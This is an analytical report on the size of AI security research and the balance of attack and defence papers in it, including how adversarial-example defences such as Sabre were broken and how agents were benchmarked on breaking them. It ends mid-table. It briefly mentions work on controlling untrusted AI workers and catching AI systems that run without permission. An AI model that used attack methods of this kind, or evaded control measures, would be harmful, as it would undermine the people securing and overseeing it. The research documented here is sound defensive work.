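The field is not small in absolute terms, with more articles than research on autonomous systems. Cybersecurity researchers published about 35,000 articles a year in the earlier period and, if their output kept growing at the same rate, about 42,000 a year between 2019 and 2024. Adversarial machine learning had 5,500 a year in those later years, about an eighth as many, though some of these belong only to machine learning and not to cybersecurity. The field is much smaller relative to AI research. ETO puts AI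 in medicine at roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in six years. Fewer than one in 50 of these concerned adversarial machine learning.

ArXiv's figures also suggest that papers on adversarial examples are a shrinking share of new research. The site received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, an increase of 96%. The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over the same period. Papers on adversarial examples grew far more slowly. In 2024 they probably appeared at a rate of about 200 a month, or 1% of arXiv's new papers. The 226 that appeared in August 2026 made up less than 0.6%. Part of this decline may come from the classifier's trouble with new vocabulary, but to explain all of it, the classifier would have to be missing almost half of the papers on adversarial examples.

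Growth also varies widely within the field. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) is a systematic review of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as loan applications or network traffic records. The number of papers on these attacks rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. Research on attacking language models, by contrast, barely existed before 2023. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, analysed 932 arXiv papers on the subject from the three and a half years up to mid-2026. The papers came from a public database with no stated rule of inclusion, so 932 is not a count of all the research on the subject.

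The field's moderate overall growth therefore seems to combine older topics that have plateaued with newer ones that are growing quickly. Researchers who work on prompt injection and those who work on altered images could reasonably give very different answers about how fast AI security is growing.

### What the conferences report

Conference submissions are another measure, and they include papers that never reach arXiv. Submissions to the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading academic conference on computer security, rose 89%, from 694 for the 2024 meeting to 1,311 for 2025, and machine-learning security was the largest topic.

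This is good evidence that the subject has become central to academic security research, but weaker evidence of growth. In NDSS Symposium's *NDSS'25 Insights*, Christina Pöpper, who co-chaired the committee that chose the papers, notes that a Chinese ranking of conferences had just moved NDSS into its top tier. She says this seems to have brought in many more papers from China. Without the new ranking, researchers might still have written some of these papers and sent them elsewhere. Pöpper also says that machine-learning security may be a noisy area, with work of mixed quality, and that its acceptance rate was not the highest.

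The rise strained peer review. The committee's 167 members wrote 3,629 reviews, or about 22 each. Pöpper warns that a committee of this size cannot handle twice as many papers without reviewing them less carefully or working unreasonable hours. If reviews become more hurried, acceptance by a conference will be weaker evidence of a paper's quality.

Practitioners have their own conferences, where a talk doesn't need an accompanying paper. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) covers 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 at three Las Vegas conferences, Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV. Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws in code, sorted the talks from both years into the same 27 topics. The share of talks about AI rose by ten percentage points from 2025 to 2026. AI talks that used attack vocabulary rose from 23 to 47, while those that used defence vocabulary fell from 19 to 17.

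These figures are seriously flawed as a measure of AI security because they combine attacks on AI with the use of AI for hacking. Many of the talks that Semgrep describes are about language models that search ordinary software for bugs, and such talks could account for the entire increase. The organisers' choices also matter, since BSidesLV added a track for AI. Semgrep has a commercial interest in the subject too, as it sells AI-assisted tools and sponsored all three events. Its count shows that AI has become a major topic among working hackers, but not how many of them attack AI systems.

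### Why a paper is becoming a poorer unit of measurement

Even before AI tools could help write papers, the number of papers was a poor guide to the number of ideas. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training that differed only in details. An attack that works on one variant would probably work on the others, so they included only one or a few in their collection.

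Iyer and colleagues measured the same problem for attacks on language models. They used a language model to extract every mention of an attack from their 932 papers, 6,366 in total. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 distinct attacks, and at most 1,133 of those were new when a paper presented them. The automated jailbreak that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 appears under 29 names in 376 papers. The exact numbers depend on the merging rules and the language model's classifications, but human checkers agreed with 92% of a sample of those classifications.

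AI-assisted writing makes the problem worse. ArXiv went from about 10,000 papers a month in 2016 to about 20,000 in 2024, and reached 40,000 two years later. Boboris attributes part of the recent growth to AI tools, which make some parts of research faster and easier. According to The Insider, arXiv's volunteer moderators are seeing more thin papers on narrow topics, and more authors splitting one piece of work into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submits many of the poor papers.

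If ten researchers wrote ten papers in 2023 and, with the help of AI, 20 in 2026, the count would double without any more people working on the subject, and their findings might not increase much either. The number of papers on adversarial examples has stayed at about 200 a month. If AI tools have raised output in this area as much as elsewhere on arXiv, people are putting less work into the subject than they did two years ago.

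In response, arXiv announced in May 2026 a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. Maruccia (2026) reports that leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes, can be enough to trigger a ban. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Boboris calls this limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools and improves its own procedures.

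The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members upload papers. The limit will therefore probably affect large laboratories less than researchers who work alone or in small groups. Some of these researchers may hold a paper back for a month, combine two short papers into one or publish elsewhere.

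The totals above end before the limit began, so it does not affect them. But any later count based on arXiv will have a break at October 2026. If the number of papers on adversarial examples falls after that date, the cause could be the limit, a loss of interest or the classifier's difficulty with new terms, and the monthly totals alone will not show which.

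## How many people do the research

Nobody has counted AI security researchers. An estimate from the paper lists suggests that about 10,000 people wrote or co-wrote a paper on adversarial examples in the latest year, and that perhaps 2,300 of them were already publishing computer science research four years earlier. People who call the field small usually have in mind a few dozen to a few hundred researchers, but those figures cover narrower groups, such as specialists in catastrophic risk.

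### Why there is no census

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) is a study of how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. It concludes that nobody can fully map AI security talent in the United States, because there is no central database and employers disclose too little. Some employers don't know how many AI security staff they have. The study cites a 2023 finding by Congress's auditors that the Department of Defense had trouble identifying its own AI workforce.

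Job titles are not much help either, because employers have not agreed on them, and a count of AI security staff would partly reflect differences in how employers name the jobs. ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, set up a coalition in October 2026 to help employers describe jobs that combine AI and security. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, as saying that a bank still describes these jobs very differently from a hospital. He hopes to have the first guidance ready by spring 2027.

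### An estimate from the paper lists

Researchers who publish leave a public record, so it is possible to estimate their number from a list of papers:

distinct authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

Suppose Ana writes three papers, one each with Ben, Chloe and Dev. The papers list six author names in total, but only four people wrote them, an average of 1.5 papers each. Multiplying the number of papers by the authors per paper, then dividing by the papers per person, gives the number of people, 3 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4.

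Waseda University's list has 2,806 papers from the latest eleven and a half months. The first 100 papers in its August 2026 section have about 4.8 authors each. These are the papers with the highest classifier confidence, not a random sample, but their average is close to the 4.75 authors per paper that Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found for computer science on arXiv between 2023 and 2025 in *Behind the Paper Explosion*. At 4.8 authors each, the 2,806 papers have about 13,500 author names in total.

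The number of papers per author is harder to estimate. It must be more than one, since at least ten people appear twice among those 100 papers from a single month. It is probably well below 2.36, the average number of papers a year for computer science authors on arXiv, because that figure covers everything they write and few of them write only about adversarial examples. The table shows how much the estimated number of researchers depends on this number.

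| Papers per author on this topic | Distinct authors |
|---|---|
| 1 (nobody writes a second paper) | 13,500 |
| 1.3 (a guess) | 10,400 |
| 1.5 | 9,000 |
| 2.36 (authors write about nothing else) | 5,700 |

A better estimate would require matching names across all 2,806 papers. This is difficult because two people may share a name, and one person's name may appear in two forms. The August list, for example, has both a "Wentao Zhao" and a "Zhao Wentao". But these problems seem to have little effect on large counts. When Li and colleagues cleaned up and matched the names of all computer science authors on arXiv in 2025, the total fell by only 1.4%.

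A larger uncertainty is which papers belong on the list. If a quarter of them are off topic, the estimate falls from 10,400 to 7,800. The list also covers only part of the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's wider count of adversarial machine learning research is about 5,500 articles a year, which under the same assumptions gives about 20,000 authors (5,500 × 4.8 ÷ 1.3). Neither estimate includes people who test models inside companies and never publish.

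### How many of the authors stay

Many of these people will write only one paper on the subject. A student may spend a summer on it, and a medical imaging specialist may join a single project to supply the scans.

Nobody has measured this turnover in AI security, but Li and colleagues measured it for computer science as a whole. They counted about 309,000 people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025. Of these, 203,928 had posted their first one after 2021, 36,574 had posted before 2021 but not that year, and only 68,081, or 22%, had also posted in 2021. Of the people who posted in 2021, 56% posted nothing in 2025.

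If authors on adversarial examples follow the same pattern, about 2,300 of the 10,400 also published in 2021. Including those who skipped that year brings the number to about 3,500.

Even 2,300 may be too high a count of experienced specialists, because it would include somebody who worked on databases in 2021 and on attacks on language models in 2025. These people have worked in computer science for some time, but the number who have worked on adversarial examples for four years is probably smaller. Newcomers to arXiv, though, are often not new to research, since about three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, many of them in medicine or engineering.

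The 22% of authors who published in both years accounted for about 44% of the papers, if the credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors. Li and colleagues counted papers this way and found that these experienced authors produced 0.99 papers each in 2025, compared with 0.33 for those who had started since 2021.

At 0.99 papers each, about 2,800 experienced researchers working on nothing else could have written all 2,806 papers on the list. This rough estimate is closer to the number of full-time jobs than the count of 10,400 names is. It assumes that a paper on adversarial examples takes as much work as any other computer science paper.

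### What the small figures count

The smallest figure comes from Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, an organisation that makes grants. In Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, the estimate is that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on five problems, and that their combined time amounts to 40 to 60 full-time jobs. The five problems are:

- protecting models from theft and tampering
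- controlling who can use them
- verifying what large computing centres are doing
- using AI workers safely when nobody is sure they can be trusted
- catching AI systems that run without permission

Chaver listed the organisations that work on each problem and estimated how many people at each one contribute. The largest estimate was 30 to 40 people, for very high security at AI companies, and the smallest was one to five, for ways to detect and stop an AI system that acts without permission inside a company. Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and says it probably missed independent researchers and unpublished work.

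Hardly anyone on the Waseda list would be among these 120 people, because altering pictures to fool a classifier does not address any of the five problems. An engineer who protects a data centre from spies, in turn, may never write a paper on adversarial examples. Chaver also left red-teaming off the shortlist because it is relatively well funded and staffed, with apparently about 200 contributors. So 120 may be a fair count of one specialty, but it is of little use for estimating how many people study attacks on models.

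80,000 Hours calls AI security a small field, and means much the same specialty by the term. It thanks Chaver for help with its guide, so the two sources are not independent.

Figures for the leading AI companies are vaguer. The Institute for Law & AI writes that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ "hundreds" of researchers on alignment, safety and security, but does not say how many of them work on security. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and it need not involve outside attackers. The Institute also mentions specialist teams at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and other large technology companies, again without numbers, so the size of corporate red teams remains largely unknown. It puts the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main group for testing AI models, at slightly over 20, but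 some of them specialise in biology.

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. Olson compares safety roles at companies that build generative AI with what those companies spend on making their systems more powerful. This comparison is a reasonable way to criticise the companies' priorities, but it leaves out universities, where much of the research on attacks takes place.

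Adding up estimated staff at organisations known for AI safety gives a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents for the whole field in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical work. Organisations classified under AI security contribute only about 20 of the 600, although staff in other categories also study jailbreaks and robustness. This method would miss a university group that has published attacks on image classifiers for ten years, unless somebody thought of it as an AI safety group. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, found no reliable estimate of the field's size for 2026 and names one from 2023 as the latest of high quality.

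Job advertisements give a larger number. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a press release from a company that trains security staff, mentions more than 2,500 open positions for AI security engineers in March 2026. These are vacancies, not people, and one vacancy may appear on several sites. Many of the jobs may also consist of using AI tools to protect a company's ordinary systems. Still, SANS Institute says this job category barely existed three years earlier, so companies clearly want to hire people with this job title.

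### Comparison with the cybersecurity workforce

Comparing AI security with the whole cybersecurity profession can also make it look tiny. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024) reports ISC2's estimate of 5.5 million cybersecurity workers worldwide in 2024. The wider estimate of 20,000 authors in adversarial machine learning works out to one for every 275 of these workers.

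This comparison divides the number of AI security researchers by the size of a workforce that mostly does not do research. Most of the 5.5 million run security for an employer. They watch for intrusions, install updates, manage passwords and check that the company follows regulations. Some do this for only part of the week. Security Magazine's *Study reveals cybersecurity workforce has grown to 3.5 million globally* (2020) describes an earlier ISC2 survey whose respondents all spent at least 25% of their time on cybersecurity.

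A fairer comparison is with people who publish cybersecurity research. They produce about 42,000 articles a year, which implies some 155,000 authors under the same assumptions as before, or nearly eight for each author in adversarial machine learning. This ratio depends only on the number of articles in each field, because the assumptions about authors cancel out. By this standard, AI security is a medium-sized branch of security research.

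The figure of 5.5 million is also getting old. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), based on 16,029 responses, no longer estimates how many extra workers employers need, because respondents now worry more about skills shortages than staff shortages. 41% said their teams lacked AI skills, more than named any other skill. But "AI" can mean using an AI tool to sort security alerts as well as protecting a model from attack, so this is weak evidence of a shortage of AI security specialists.

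### The shortage of people who can judge a defence

There is better evidence that the field lacks people who can tell whether a defence works. Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, and conference reviewers usually have many other papers to read.

Nicholas Carlini wrote in 2020 that a single conference could receive 50 to 100 submissions proposing defences. With three reviewers for each, that makes 150 to 300 reviews. Members of the NDSS committee wrote an average of 22 reviews each for the 2025 meeting. If a skilled reviewer needed two days per paper to build and run an adaptive attack, that workload would take 44 working days, all unpaid. Few people could spare that much time, so reviewers will usually have to rely on the tests that the defence's designers ran.

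Conferences can find more reviewers by drawing on the growing number of authors. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, according to Li and colleagues, while the number of people submitting grew 25-fold. ICLR and another large conference, ICML, now require many authors to review other people's papers in return. This does more to increase the number of reviewers than to ensure they have the right skills. Two-thirds of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 had first posted one within the previous four years, and someone who writes a good paper on image recognition may never have tried to break a defence.

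The names on the main papers about testing defences show how few people specialise in this. Carlini is an author of both *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and *The Attacker Moves Second*, which came out six years later. One might expect less overlap in a field with thousands of authors.

Employers describe a similar shortage. 80,000 Hours says that the field has far more junior than senior people, and that few employees have both security skills and AI expertise, even at leading AI companies. It advises hiring security professionals and teaching them about AI, because teaching security to AI experts takes longer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, yet it found very few programmes that train people for AI security. The board selects employers for their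 relevance to problems such as catastrophic risk, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Some of these jobs also probably involve protecting offices and servers, which does not help anyone evaluate defences against adversarial examples.

More training programmes alone may not help quickly, because trainees need supervisors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and reports that experienced researchers who could guide them are hard to find. Supervision may also affect who stays in research. Li and colleagues found that 71% of authors who wrote their first computer science paper with an established colleague published again within three years, compared with 52% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers. Established researchers may pick the most committed students, so the difference does not prove that supervision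 is the cause. If it is, a field with few senior researchers will lose many juniors before they become senior.

### AI agents as researchers

Until recently, it was reasonable to use these counts of people to measure how much research a field can do. Li and colleagues attribute 99% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv between 2022 and 2025 to a larger number of authors and only 1% to higher output per author, dividing credit for each paper among its authors. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 became 41% more productive, but the many newcomers with low output kept the average flat. The number of papers was therefore still a fairly good guide to the number of people, even though AI tools were already common.

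AI agents could change this, because they can carry out parts of the research as well as help write it up. *AutoAdvExBench*, the test by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, measures how well agents can break defences, which is one of the field's central jobs. The agent receives the paper describing a defence, along with its code, and has to alter a set of images within a fixed limit so that the defended model gets them wrong. Carlini and his co-authors guided their agent through four stages, in which it had to get the defence running, put the defence into a form that let the agent calculate a gradient, try a single gradient step, and then repeat the step many times.

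The test included real defences, with the code that researchers had published, and simpler versions written as exercises for students. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, the agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on real research code, and anyone choosing between the two models by exercise scores alone would have picked the one that broke fewer real defences.

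These scores are from early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that 21% is best treated as a minimum for what agents can do now. In 2026, AI agents also improved on published attack algorithms. Ordinary software security has progressed even faster. According to 80,000 Hours, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in their first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the whole previous year. AI security may not see a similar jump, because Firefox is conventional software, but the example shows how quickly a team's output can change while its headcount stays the same.

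Agents might ease the shortage of reviewers. A conference could run an agent on every submitted defence. At the 2025 success rate, it would break about 21 out of 100 if the submissions resembled the real defences in the test. A reviewer could easily confirm each success by feeding the altered images to the model and checking its answers. A failure would be much less informative, because the defence might be strong or the agent might not have managed to run the code, so someone with experience would still have to look at the other 79.

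That may partly explain why demand is moving towards senior people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that recent developments in AI have made organisations keener to hire researchers who can work without much supervision, and less in need of beginners. If agents take over the routine testing on which beginners used to learn, the field could become more productive while training fewer of the people it most lacks. Its output would also depend more on who can pay for computing. Three researchers with a large budget could then test more defences than a university department of thirty, and a count of authors would not show this.

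## What gets published: attacks, defences and the divide between two communities

AI security researchers publish more papers on attacks than on defences, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers one counts. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, by Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The ratio is much higher at security conferences than at general AI conferences, and the two communities have different ideas of what makes a good paper.

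### How Zhang counted

Zhang started with 16 systematization papers on the security and privacy of AI and hand-labelled the works they cite, using each work's title and the citing paper's description, and checking the abstract if the label was still unclear. A work counted as an attack if it mainly contributed a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly contributed a way to prevent, detect or limit such exploitation. Zhang excluded surveys, datasets and papers with no dominant contribution. Removing duplicate titles left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

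Zhang then counted the attack and defence papers in more surveys, on subjects such as deepfakes and jailbreaks. The ratio ranged from 0.31 to 5.13 across the 15 surveys for which Zhang calculated one, with a mean of 2.15.

That mean exaggerates the imbalance, because high ratios pull an average up more than low ones pull it down. If one survey cites 40 attacks and 10 defences and another cites the reverse, the totals are equal, but the attack-to-defence ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.13. Pooling the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. Zhang's average also omits a survey of machine unlearning (methods for making a trained model forget some of its data) that has 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it lowers the pooled ratio to 1.45.

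### How the choice of surveys affects the ratio

The figure of 1.24 is also fragile. Before the removal of duplicates, the 16 bibliographies contained 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. A single survey of black-box attacks supplied 172 of those attack papers and only five defences. Another survey, on certified robustness, supplied 162 of the defence papers. (A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer.)

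| Surveys included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the survey of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the survey of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Adding or removing one survey can therefore move the ratio of attacks to defences from near balance to almost two to one. The direction is more stable, since 12 of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defences.

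Whether a survey is attack-heavy or defence-heavy depends largely on its subject. The five most attack-heavy surveys each cover one kind of attack or evasion, and three of the four defence-heavy ones cover a defensive method. Zhang's result therefore partly reflects how many surveys of each type were in the sample.

The ratio also depends on the labels. Zhang classed methods for hiding from facial recognition as attacks because they make a model fail, but somebody who uses one to avoid surveillance would probably call it a defence. Swapping the labels in that one survey lowers the ratio from 1.40 to 1.26. Labelling by main contribution also hides some defensive work, because a paper that presents a new attack and ends by testing a fix counts only as an attack.

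Finally, because surveys lag behind new research, the ratio says little about prompt injection or attacks on agents.

### Differences between conferences

In Zhang's sample, security conferences and journals published 189 attacks and 90 defences, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defences, or 1.12 to 1. The remaining 123 attacks and 131 defences appeared in preprints or papers published elsewhere.

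| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50; IEEE S&P 3.00; NDSS 2.33; ACM CCS 1.95 |
| General AI and machine learning | ICLR 0.95; ICML 0.84; NeurIPS 0.82; AAAI 0.71 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00; ICCV 10.00; CVPR 4.64 |

All four leading security conferences publish more attack papers than defence papers, while all four general AI conferences publish slightly more defence papers. The average ratio of attacks to defences across AI venues is modest, even though it includes the computer vision conferences, which have the highest ratios of all. Some of these ratios are based on very few papers. ECCV's ratio of 17.00, for example, probably reflects 17 attack papers and one defence paper.

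*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), an older survey, provides a check that does not depend on citations. It covers more than 400 papers from the previous three years at six leading venues. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision venues. Even if all the other papers were about attacks, there would be about 0.35 attack papers per defence paper at the machine-learning venues and 1.5 at the vision venues.

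Vision conferences are more attack-heavy than machine-learning ones in both counts, so that difference is probably real. But the share of defences at both kinds of conference is much larger in the direct count. The different periods covered may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that the surveys in Zhang's sample cite attacks more readily than defences, in which case 1.24 overstates the imbalance in what researchers publish.

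Most defences are published outside the security conferences. *Landseer* (2026), a review of defences for machine learning, draws on 54 works, of which 28 appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR and only seven at the four leading security conferences. The machine-learning conferences publish far more papers overall, so the difference is not evidence that their reviewers prefer defences.

### Why attacks may be easier to publish

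The most basic reason that attacks are easier to publish than defences is that an attack needs to succeed only once, while a defence has to withstand every attack its threat model allows. For example, a defence with a 90% chance of surviving each of ten unrelated attacks would have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten. A new attack with only a 10% chance of working on each of ten unrelated models would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working on at least one, which may be enough for a paper. Real attacks resemble each other, as do real models, so the true difference is smaller, but attacks still have the advantage.

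Researchers can also choose conditions that suit their attack. In federated learning, for example, participants train a shared model by sending in updates calculated from their private data, and an attacker may try to reconstruct the data from an update. Zhang notes that these attacks often work best when each update comes from a single example. The designer of a defence has to show that it works in more realistic settings as well, without making the model much less accurate or much slower. (Unrealistic threat models are also a common complaint among companies.)

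Researchers don't compare new attacks with old ones very strictly either. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that each new gradient attack beats its predecessors in its inventors' own tests, but these tests use different settings and allow different numbers of queries to the model, which makes the results too optimistic. The harm is limited, because an attack that is no better than its rivals may still work, whereas an overrated defence leaves people exposed.

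Novelty is also easier to demonstrate for attacks, because every new model is a new target. The release of OpenAI's GPT models brought a surge of papers on membership inference, working out whether a particular text was in the training data. According to Zhang, many of these papers had weak tests. A defence also tends to look temporary, since a later attack may break it, while the discovery of a weakness keeps its prestige even after the attack is out of date.

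But finding a flaw does not guarantee publication. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a reviewer for the IEEE conference writes that a paper also needs a scientific framing, because without one a striking finding reads like a technical report. The reviewer saw the committee make one exception, accepting a thinly framed paper because the flaws it reported were so serious. A defence probably could not get in the same way, because its importance depends on evidence that it works.

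Some defences are also beyond what a university can build. A researcher with ordinary laboratory equipment can work out a neural network's design from the power its chip consumes or the signals the chip gives off, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Defences can also interfere with each other, since one that makes a model more robust may make it leak more about its training data. Companies that do protect their models have little reason to publish the details. Zhang cites a survey of model extraction that reports no known industry defences against several types of the attack. Companies may have such defences without publishing them, in which case the literature makes defence look more neglected than it is.

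These explanations are plausible, but Zhang's sample contains only published papers that a survey cited, so it cannot show whether researchers write fewer defence papers or reviewers reject more of them. Carlini estimates that a single conference can receive dozens of defences, which suggests that researchers write plenty. If reviewers do reject many of them, they are often right to, because a defence that fails is worse than none if people rely on it. Judging attacks more strictly would be a better remedy than judging defences more leniently.

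### Whether attacks should come first

The opposing view is that an attack-heavy literature is healthy in a field still learning what its threats are. Carlini (2024) argues in *Why I attack* that nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken. He wrote the essay in reply to a professor whose defences he had broken, so he has a stake in the question, but the point is sound. Certified defences, for instance, are proven to protect against kinds of attack that somebody first had to discover. Research on attacks can also show that a threat is weaker than people believed, as it has for some attacks on federated learning.

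Zhang accepts this for new topics but has two objections to applying it to the whole field. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction for years, so another attack in these areas may be worth less than a better defence. And an imbalance caused by the field's youth should have shrunk as the field grew, but the gap between attack and defence papers widened from 2017 to 2022.

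The second objection is weak because the gap is a difference between two counts, and it may have widened only because the field grew. If researchers publish 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers one year, and 120 and 100 some years later, the gap grows from 2 to 20 while the ratio stays at 1.2.

A better test is to compare old topics with new ones. If attacks come first and defences catch up, surveys of newer topics should have a higher ratio of attack papers to defence papers. Zhang's tables allow a rough comparison, although the pooled totals may count some papers twice. Four surveys on language models cover 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, or 1.81 to 1, while three on adversarial examples, an older topic, cover 108 and 83, or 1.30 to 1. Membership inference, also an older topic, is nearly even at 105 to 104, but only because one of its three surveys is specifically about defences.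 Without that survey the ratio is 1.76 to 1, almost the same as for language models. Overall, the evidence slightly favours the view that attacks come first, but there are too few surveys to settle the matter.

The argument is stronger for some attack papers than others. A paper that reveals a new kind of weakness helps people decide what to defend against, and one that breaks a published defence shows them what not to rely on. Few papers break published defences. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else combined. So the field could have too many attack papers overall but too few that test defences.

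Others might object that the field mainly lacks people who turn existing defences into working protection. Many defences make a model slower or less accurate, or require hardware changes, and more papers will not solve these problems. Zhang concedes that this may be the main obstacle in some areas but replies that defences kept inside companies do not add to a shared understanding of what works.

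Zhang proposes no specific incentives, but one already exists at USENIX Security, the security conference with the highest ratio of attacks to defences. Its organiser, USENIX, has awarded the Internet Defense Prize since 2014, with funding from Meta, for working prototypes, particularly for prevention and defence. The prize covers all of internet security, so its effect on AI research may be small, but it has not been enough to balance the conference's output of attacks and defences.

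### Two communities with different rules

The submission rules at USENIX Security also show how security researchers define the limits of their field. Its 2026 and 2027 calls for papers describe it as a systems security conference. Work on machine learning must be relevant to the wider systems security community, and the organisers will reject out-of-scope papers without review. Each paper must set out a threat model, including who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, and how general and practical the attack is.

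To be in scope, a paper on robustness must also involve someone trying to make the system fail. A method that helps a car recognise road signs through rain would be out of scope, while one that protects it from someone who puts misleading stickers on the signs could be in scope. The two papers might use almost identical training techniques, and a machine-learning researcher could reasonably regard them as the same contribution, but to a security researcher only the second is about security.

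USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), for the 2025 meeting, put the security of AI and the use of AI for security under one heading. Later calls separate them, so a paper on detecting phishing sites with a language model now belongs under web security. The 2025 call also listed attacks with new insights, techniques or results as a separate topic, with no equivalent for defences. The next two calls omitted that topic. Several other topics in the 2025 call included defensive work, so this is only weak evidence of a preference for attacks.

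The scope rule cannot explain Zhang's ratios, because those data end in 2025, before the 2026 meeting. It could raise or lower later ratios, since it may exclude both defences that are mainly improved training methods and attacks that no realistic attacker would use. The rule also shows how the dispute has changed since 2016, when a reviewer told Carlini that his work was not about computer security. USENIX now lists adversarial examples, poisoning and prompt injection as suitable subjects, and the dispute is about which papers on them are in scope.

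The two communities also learn different habits. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes security professionals as thinking about data in terms of access and integrity, and machine-learning professionals as treating it as material for analysis. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the norms of security research in 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language-processing systems, all from that field's conferences and journals. None of the papers reported private disclosure of a flaw to the system's maker before publication. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and 36% provided no usable code.

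This is partly because many of these researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or older ones such as Google's BERT, where a private warning may seem pointless. Some may also have warned a company without mentioning it. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention warnings either. USENIX Security warned that it might reject papers submitted to its 2026 meeting if their authors had not reported flaws before submission and gave no convincing reason for the delay. It also required authors to share their code and data with reviewers or explain why they could not.

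## Whether the results last: broken defences and the comparison with cryptography

Most defences against adversarial examples that researchers have re-tested failed against attacks designed specifically for them. The main exception is adversarial training, which has held up since 2018 but protects a model only part of the time. Attacks have lasted much better, and the gradient method from 2013 is still the standard way to fool an image classifier.

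### How researchers test a defence

Many tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The tester first measures the model's ordinary accuracy on 10,000 pictures that it did not see in training. She then limits the attacker, commonly to a change of 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, in each colour value. For every picture she repeats the following step, often 100 times or more:

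new picture = clip(old picture + α × sign(∇ₓ J))

As in the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the model's error. α is the step length, and "clip" returns any value past the limit to the allowed range. The model's *robust accuracy* is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly after the attack.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Carlini points out that image classifiers should be easier to check than ordinary software, because anyone who can train a neural network can also attack it with gradient descent, which can't be used to find bugs in a compiled program. In practice, a weak defence can easily survive an attack of this kind if its gradients are flat or misleading.

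### How a minus sign broke a published defence

Carlini's example in the talk was Sabre, a defence that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted in 2024. Sabre filters each picture to remove an attacker's changes before it reaches the classifier. With the designers' code, the model correctly classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the code, accuracy on his sample rose to 100%.

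An attack should lower accuracy, so each step was evidently making the model less likely to misclassify the images. Carlini reversed the steps by adding one character to the test, a minus sign in front of α, and left the defence unchanged. Accuracy fell to 5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

This was Carlini's fourth break of Sabre. The designers had released new code after each of the first three, as he describes in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

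| Version of Sabre's code | What misled the test | Carlini's change | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 |
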